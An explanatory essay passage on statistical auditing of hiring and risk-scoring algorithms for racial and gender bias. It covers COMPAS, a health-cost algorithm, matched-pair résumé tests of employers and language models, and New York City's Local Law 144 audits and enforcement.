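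Although the arithmetic makes some gap unavoidable, the gap still does harm. Black defendants who would not be rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a damaging label. But an error rate, like an impact ratio, depends partly on who is in the pool, so it can change even when nobody is treated differently. If police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people whom COMPAS correctly scored as low risk, the Black false positive rate would have fallen to 23%, with every existing label unchanged.

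*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing error had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affected the figures in the table's last row but had little effect on the error rates. A deeper problem is that arrests depend on policing as well as behavior, so even a perfectly calibrated score may be predicting the wrong thing.

### When the outcome is the fault

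Health systems used an algorithm's scores to choose patients for a program that gave extra help to people with complex needs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program, while doctors helped decide about patients from the 55th to the 96th.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with how sick patients were. The algorithm predicted future health-care costs, and its scores matched those costs similarly well for Black and white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with about 26% more chronic illnesses around the 97th percentile. They had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and predicted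 costs understated their need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who checked only calibration against cost would have passed this algorithm. The error was the choice of cost as the outcome, and more cost data would not have exposed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had medical records. An auditor of a hiring tool likewise needs a second measure of success. If a company gives its best sales territories to men, sales figures will understate women's ability, and a screener that predicts sales accurately will underrate women who apply.

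*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation state who chose each label and how, and highlight labels at high risk of bias. Employers could reasonably do the same for their performance measures.

### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

Even a good measure of success normally covers only the people an employer hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the problem is called verification bias in medicine, where doctors give definitive tests mainly to patients they already suspect are ill.

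The missing results can mislead an auditor about the whole system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all loan applicants. Past discrimination can also make the people it harmed look unusually strong. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models a hiring manager who demands more of Black applicants than of others. The Black applicants who are hired tend to have strengths that aren't in the records, so an algorithm trained on those hires ends up favoring Black applicants and would overestimate those who lack these strengths.

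Suppose a screener recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 210 of those 300 succeed. Without further assumptions, an auditor knows only that between 0 and 700 of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, so the false negative rate is between 0% and 77%. Assuming that the rejected applicants would have done no better than the recommended ones lowers the upper limit only to 70%. Such bounds are valid, but they are usually too wide to support a conclusion unless the auditor can justify a stronger assumption.

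Hiring some rejected applicants at random gives a much better answer. If the employer hires 50 of the 700 and ten succeed, an estimated 140 of the 700 would have succeeded, a false negative rate of 40%. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 51%. To compare groups, the auditor would need a sample from each. The employer would also make 40 poor hires, and the method would be hard to defend for jobs where failure is dangerous, such as driving a bus. Interviewing the random sample instead would be cheaper, but the audit would then rely on the interviewers' judgment.

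Differences between human reviewers can provide similar evidence without deliberate experiments. Suppose an employer assigns applications to recruiters at random, and the recruiters pass 40%, 60% and 80% of applicants. The success rates among the people they pass are 70%, 65% and 60%. Extending a straight line through these points to a pass rate of 100% suggests that 55% of all applicants would succeed. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of bail judges to measure whether judges treated defendants with the same underlying risk differently by race.

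This approach depends on random assignment, and its result for people whom every recruiter rejects is an extrapolation. It is also poorly suited to automated screening, because if one model with one cutoff assesses everybody, there are no lenient and strict reviewers to compare. Records from before the employer adopted the tool might help if the applicants have not changed much since then.

Statistical corrections have the same problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for cases where the person deciding saw information that is missing from the records. Its exact estimates require that no such hidden information affected who was selected, and that every type of person had some chance of selection. An automated screener might meet the first requirement if the auditor has all its inputs, but a fixed cutoff violates the second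 because everyone below it is rejected. Statistical corrections therefore cannot easily replace admitting some people at random when the screener is automated.

### Validation against job performance

Industrial psychologists faced these problems long before anyone used AI to hire. When an employer defends a test as job-related, the usual statistical evidence is the correlation between test scores and later performance. A correlation of 0 means that scores have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

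A test can be useful even if its correlation with later performance looks low. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between AI-scored video interviews and performance at five organizations. If scores and performance both follow normal distributions, about 58% of people in the top half of scores would also be in the top half of performance, compared with 50% under a lottery. Conventional interviews are not very accurate either. They explain about 9% of the variation in performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, according to a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people described in Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024). The two figures come from different jobs and performance measures, so they do not show that human interviewers are better.

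Correlations among hires tend to be too low because the employer has already removed most of the low scorers. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they often correct for it:

corrected r = r × u / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires. If r is 0.24 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.35. The formula assumes that the straight-line relationship seen among hires also holds among rejected applicants, for whom nobody has observed it. An auditor should therefore ask for the uncorrected figure as well.

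Supervisors' ratings, a common measure of performance, can be biased too. Suppose 70% of hires in each of two groups do well, but supervisors overlook a fifth of the good performers in group B. The recorded success rates would be 70% for group A and 56% for group B. A hit-rate test would wrongly suggest that the employer had been too lenient with group B, and a vendor that calibrated its scores to these ratings would give the group's future applicants lower scores. The tool would then look better in a validation study, because its scores would match the supervisors' ratings more closely.

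### Recent evidence on AI screeners

Several recent studies test whether AI helps employers choose better, though they measure different things. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for performance data by testing a language model on pairs of résumés created from 186 job descriptions. One résumé in each pair has one, two or three more relevant qualifications, and the model must pick the stronger one or decline to choose.

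With three extra qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right at least 98% of the time. With one, GPT-5 was right 83% to 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87% to 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B was right 44% to 50% of the time, mostly because it abstained. Scores fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers used real résumés from Reddit. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

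This is a useful minimum requirement, because a screener that cannot recognize an extra relevant qualification can hardly be said to choose on merit. But it measures agreement with the job description, so if an employer lists a degree that the work does not require, a screener gets credit for preferring people who have one.

Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Chicago Booth reports that applicants interviewed by AI were more likely to receive offers and to stay in their jobs. Random assignment makes this good evidence about interviewing, but humans made every hiring decision, so the experiment does not show that automated scoring or rejection works.

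*Decision Traces* (2026) found that, among insurance agents, the keywords hiring systems use as signs of experience predicted worse performance. That is a good reason to check such keywords before screening on them, but the way employers choose whom to hire could also explain this result. If an employer hires people without the keywords only when they are impressive in some other way, those people may outperform its other hires, even if the keywords are a good sign among applicants as a whole.

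## Controlled experiments: sending matched applications to a system

A matched-pair test sends the same qualifications under a woman's name and a man's name, so it can show whether a rejected woman would have been accepted if she were a man. Records of real applicants cannot show this. Social scientists used these tests on human employers for decades before using them on software.

### Résumé experiments on employers

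For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés to answer more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. For most ads, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

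Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The résumés sent to one employer had to differ, because identical ones would have revealed the experiment. Random assignment made the two sets equivalent only on average. An auditor testing software can usually submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, which gives a more precise comparison.

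For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran the much larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalyzed for repeated rejections. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 companies, with each company's jobs in different counties. They sent most jobs eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Across 83,643 applications, employers responded within 30 days to 25.1% of those with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The ratio of the two rates, 0.92, would pass the four-fifths rule.

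Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, with the false discovery rate held to 5%. Some companies favored men and others favored women, but these preferences canceled out overall. The gaps in contact rates varied little with the outside software that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused them.

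### Counting the pairs that disagree

An auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a screener twice, once under name A and once under name B.

| | Passed under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed under name A | 480 | 40 |
| Rejected under name A | 20 | 460 |

The screener passes 520 of the 1,000 résumés under name A and 500 under name B, so the impact ratio is 0.96. An ordinary z-test, which treats these as 2,000 unrelated applications, gives a p-value of 0.37. But most of the variation the test allows for comes from differences between résumés, and here both names had the same résumés.

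McNemar's test removes that variation by using only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the name had no effect, each of those 60 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the two counts:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

The p-value is about 0.01, so the screener very probably responds to the name. The effect is small. The 95% interval is 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points for the gap and 0.93 to 0.99 for the impact ratio, so the screener would pass a non-inferiority test with a limit of 0.8, or even 0.9.

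Passing the four-fifths rule should not reassure an employer much, because the rule is the wrong standard for this kind of evidence. It concerns unequal results, whereas a matched-pair experiment tests for unequal treatment of applicants with the same qualifications. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer who decides whom to contact based partly on perceived race or sex has at least nominally violated the Civil Rights Act. They are less sure that such an experiment would win a lawsuit by itself.

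Pairing also greatly reduces the sample an auditor needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the number of pairs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs that disagree) / (gap)²

If the two applications get different decisions in 6% of pairs and the gap between groups is two percentage points, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs to detect the gap. Detecting the same gap in ordinary records, between 52% and 50%, would take about 9,800 applicants in each group.

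### Passing every pair with a ratio of 0.70

A screener that ignores names but marks down career breaks can produce a large disparity that a name-swap test misses. Suppose it passes 60% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one. If 20% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have had a break, the selection rates are

men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

women: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

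The impact ratio is 0.70, yet changing the names would not alter a single decision.

The auditor could find the cause by submitting résumés with and without a career break. If the break itself leads to the rejections, this test would show an effect of 50 percentage points. Multiplying that effect by the 30-point difference between men and women in how common breaks are gives 15 points, which is the whole gap between them. The 50-point effect comes from queries, but the 30-point difference has to come from records of real applicants. Neither number shows whether people who have taken breaks do the job worse.

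Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that hiding names from a real system might achieve little. They had GPT-3.5 rate applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender barely changed the impact ratios. A statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

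### Language models as résumé screeners

Two experiments from 2024 had opposite results. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the documents are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. When they compared white men's names with Black men's, the white names did better every time.

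These percentages count significant results and do not measure the size of the gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyzes the data, also notes that Wilson and Caliskan averaged their results by model or occupation, which can hide large gaps for individual jobs.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and asked eight language models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias may have caused these differences.

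Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared more models. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and white names, matched to real entry-level job postings, and asked for a yes or no on whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. They also ran 48,048 pairs with male and female names on 13 of the models. These are five of the results:

| Model and release date | Passed only with white name | Passed only with Black name | Racial gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
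|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favoring white names | 1.92, favoring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | Not significant | 5.80, favoring women |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61, favoring Black names | 1.85, favoring women |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favoring Black names | 0.84, favoring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | Not significant | Not significant |

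GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored white names. Seven later models favored Black names, even after a Bonferroni correction. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between model generations, which fits the data, but they tested only one model from 2023.

Most of these gaps are far too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap, which disadvantages men. The model passed only about a quarter of candidates, so a gap of 5.8 points produces an impact ratio of roughly 0.79.

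GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference between groups, but changing the name still changed its decision in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of them, a larger share than for GPT-3.5. The changes went in both directions about equally often. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to give the same answer every time, so random variation should not explain many of these changes. A system can therefore treat groups similarly on average while some individuals still gain or lose an interview because of their names.

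In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert, to estimate a salary for each version. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

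The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. One candidate was a "technical lead" as a man and a "people manager" as a woman. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both genders. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, men still received higher estimates from three of four models in the recruiter role, but from only one of four in the expert role. The main result is best read as the effect of a whole style of self-presentation.

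Other recent experiments found little. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed its main analysis before data collection. Its hiring test could reliably detect a gap of about half a percentage point, so low power is unlikely to explain the result there. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents, four of 34 results survived correction, though a larger study might find more.

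### Why the results conflict

The same model can appear biased in opposite directions in different experiments. GPT-4o-mini favored women when Gao and colleagues asked whom to interview, but it gave male versions higher salaries when Keita and colleagues asked about pay. GPT-3.5 favored white and male names in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority candidates higher. Gaebler and colleagues supplied full résumés and interview transcripts and asked for a written assessment along with the rating, while Gao and colleagues supplied short structured profiles and asked for a one-word answer.

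Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating applications and ranking them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. A model might rate two candidates 4 but still put one first when it has to rank them.

Realistic detail can also reveal a bias that a simple prompt does not. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, a much larger gap than in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

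In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same. This difference remains unexplained, and a change that large in the pass rate could easily alter an impact ratio.

Results for a model in general are a poor guide to a particular hiring tool built on it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names and found no overall effect of names, but signs of possible differences for particular combinations of model and job. It recommends validating the model and the decision rule together for each job. This is sensible, and it means a vendor should repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt or the cutoff.

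### What a name signals

Employers might be reacting to social class when they see a distinctively Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who chose that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates among names of the same race and sex. Their experiment might have lacked the statistical power to detect such differences, but *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) estimates that race and sex explain nearly all the variation in contact rates across the experiment's 76 first names.

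This is good evidence that employers respond mainly to the race and sex a name suggests. They might still attach a class stereotype to Black names as a whole, but rejecting people on that basis would also be discrimination.

Language models may respond to how often a name appears in text, so the evidence from employers is not conclusive for them. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the main result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

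Using many names, such as the 320 first names in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), makes a result less dependent on any one of them. But this does not help when a whole group of names also suggests something else. *AgentFairBench* warns that Hispanic names may also suggest that a person was born abroad. Tests based on names also leave out many people, such as the many Black applicants who do not have distinctively Black names.

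### More queries do not make the résumés realistic

Queries to software cost little, so an auditor can send enough applications to avoid the small samples that make employers' records inconclusive. A larger sample makes the result more precise, but only for the kind of résumé the auditor submits.

Suppose a screener scores résumés in whole points out of 100, passes those with at least 70, and deducts two points for name B. The name changes the decision only for résumés that would otherwise score 70 or 71. If 3% of the auditor's résumés fall in that range, the test will show a gap of three percentage points between the pass rates for the two names. If 12% of the employer's real applicants with name B fall in that range, the deduction lowers their pass rate by 12 percentage points. By sending a million more similar résumés, the auditor could measure the three-point gap almost perfectly but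 still wouldn't know how much the deduction affects real applicants.

The best solution is to take a random sample of the employer's own applications and change the names, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with the teaching applications. The auditor should also treat all versions of one résumé as a cluster, because submitting a résumé under 50 pairs of names provides more information about that résumé but not about other applicants.

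Language models also complicate these tests because they often choose their words partly at random. If a screener passes a borderline résumé half the time under any name, the two decisions will differ in half of the pairs made from it. These differences should favor each name equally often, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they make a real effect harder to detect. An auditor can measure how much of the disagreement is noise by submitting some résumés twice under the same name. Turning off the randomness, as Gao and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but an employer's product may leave it on.

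A vendor may also forbid testing or refuse access. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no outsider had audited an AI résumé screener for racial or gender bias. The experiments on language models described here did not test vendors' finished hiring products. Researchers could apply to employers that use a product, as Kline and colleagues applied to large companies, but they would see only the employer's response, which may reflect a recruiter's decision as well as the software's advice. Kline and colleagues write that the legal standing of organizations that test employers remains unresolved. Even with access, an auditor has to consider whether the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

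### Auditing one decision at a time

An employer that finds a gap between groups may also want to know which applicants were harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running a matched-pair test on every real decision. The auditor scores an applicant, changes the protected attributes and close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for human review. Because the test starts with real applicants, it avoids unrealistic résumés.

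Barach tried this on models trained on two public datasets, neither of which records hiring decisions. The first was census data, with an income above $50,000 used as a proxy for a job applicant's success. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of the people the model rejected because of their protected attributes, compared with 6% for a random review of the same size.

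In the second dataset, COMPAS, the individual changes fell far short of the group gap, although Barach also argues that they add up to it. The model gave Black defendants the favorable result 27 percentage points less often than white defendants, but changing race would have altered the result for only about 4% of Black defendants. Other inputs correlated with race, which may include prior offenses, accounted for most of the gap. Correcting every flagged decision therefore raised the impact ratio only from 0.65 to 0.70.

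On the census data, correction raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45, but mostly by turning approvals into rejections. The method flagged 8% of all decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have become approvals, so the other 7.1% must have been approvals that would have become rejections. The model had approved only 12.8% of people, so correcting every flagged decision would have cut approvals roughly in half. Barach recommends human review instead of automatic correction, and these figures strongly support that advice.

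The method would be harder to apply to a language model reading résumés. The auditor would have to repeat each query to check that a changed decision was not due to chance. Sex is a single column in a table of data, but in a résumé it may show in past jobs, club memberships and choice of words. The auditor would have to decide which of these to change along with the name, and which to keep as genuine qualifications.

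## Field studies: what New York City's compulsory audits produced

Outside researchers can seldom test a vendor's hiring product, but New York City requires employers to pay for such tests. Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and enforced from July 5, 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, but need not do so by age or disability. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.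 Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

### Turning scores into rates

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that produces scores calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then uses scoring rates instead of selection rates to calculate the impact ratio.

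The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the employer's cutoff, but may learn little from the result about who gets an interview.

| Rank by score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 21 to 100 | 34 | 46 |
| 101 to 200 | 50 | 50 |

Half the men and half the women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

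The problem also arises with less lopsided patterns. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the ratio is 0.82 when the cutoff is the median but 0.64 when only the top tenth pass. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auditing the Audits* that the median is an unrealistic cutoff because employers set their own thresholds. They want auditors to report disparities along the whole range of scores.

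### What the rule leaves to the auditor

The rule doesn't require a p-value or confidence interval, even though the differences in its own example could easily be due to chance. In that example, an imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 combinations of sex and race have ratios below 0.8, and the lowest, for Asian women, is 0.33. But the smallest groups have only four members, and a chi-square test across all 14 groups gives a p-value of about 0.53. This means a tool that treated all groups alike would produce differences at least this large about half the time. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each category, so readers can run such a test themselves.

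The law also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Some auditors have issued their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues describe one that declared tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

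Auditors who use the 2% exception to leave out a category's impact ratio must still explain the exclusion and report the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. If they follow this rule, anyone can calculate the missing ratio, which limits the harm the exception can do.

The provision for test data is harder to defend. The rule allows an audit to use data that did not come from real use of the tool if there are too few records for "a statistically significant bias audit". It does not define this phrase, and statistical significance is a property of a measured gap rather than of an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough imaginary applicants the ratios will come out close to 1, however the tool scores real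 applicants.

Vendors can also pool the records of several employers. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records before it can rely on a pooled audit, but the rule sets no minimum share. An employer that has never used the tool need not contribute any. Pooling can mask gaps at particular positions, as it did in the pymetrics data, and leave readers unsure whose applicants the audit describes. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that different companies had posted for tools from the hiring-assessment vendor HireVue. They thought audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses.

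Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as the employer discloses the exclusion. An employer with one bad year could ask its auditor to leave that year out.

### Searching for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of leading internship providers and companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs.

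| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants by mail or email.

The study found no posted audit for 95% of employers, but it cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or one that it posted where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit violates the law.

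The definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each is covered, but it could use the same software on the same applicants and not be covered if it weighted all three equally. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly conclude that the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role.

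Many employers seem to take this view. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped for jobs in New York City. That could be a success for the law, but nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software treated applicants more equally.

### Good results are easier to publish

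In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This looked reassuring, but employers had decided which results the public would see.

An employer with a poor result has good reason to keep it private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The law does not protect an employer whose published audit becomes evidence in such a suit. Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact cases, but private plaintiffs can still use the audit results.

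Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 of those with bad results do, the public sees 30 good audits and two bad ones. About 6% of the published audits report a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all audits.

Some evidence suggests that employers publish audits selectively. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took its audit down before the students began searching, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not explain why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in the city. This evidence doesn't show how common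 selective publication is, but it makes the published ratios poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

### Reading 116 published audits

Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection from every audit they could find up to early November 2024. It contained 116 audits in 44 reports, with each audit covering one tool and one position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

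At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This result is closer than it looks to the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio.

The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of nonwhite applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. Small groups often produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

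Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

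The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

The city's other official example, a résumé screener, shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 75 of 164 Black women, an impact ratio of 0.88, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants was unknown. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.50 if the leading group's selection rate stayed the same.

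In the audits that disclosed how many applicants' group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme bound, because those applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which would take almost no extra work. If the screener in the example had selected 120 of the 250, the range for Black women would narrow to between 0.49 and 1.32. That range is still too wide to settle the question, so employers also need to persuade more applicants to answer demographic questions.

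The reports also had simpler faults. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires it, and in 62% they could not identify the job. Some selection rates did not match the counts printed beside them. The city's own example has a similar error. Its race table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, but the counts in its table of combined groups add up to 172 of 395. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first counts and 0.84 using the second.

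Comparisons over time were also difficult. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first audit. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the public record of the earlier result.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The audit found the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential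 violations.

The 17 potential violations were unproven and concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain a difference this large. The department made its decisions without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

The department's sample also could not include companies that hid a bad audit or never commissioned one, a gap that better reviewing could not fix. The department had found the 32 companies in lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had at least tried to comply.

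The department relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Routing calls correctly would solve only part of the problem, because a rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing that software played the predominant role in the decision.

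Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits, describe the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better complaint handling, more technical advice and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

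The department's claim about noncompliance is weak because its methods could not have detected much. The published evidence doesn't prove the opposite claim either, for the reasons Wright and colleagues give.

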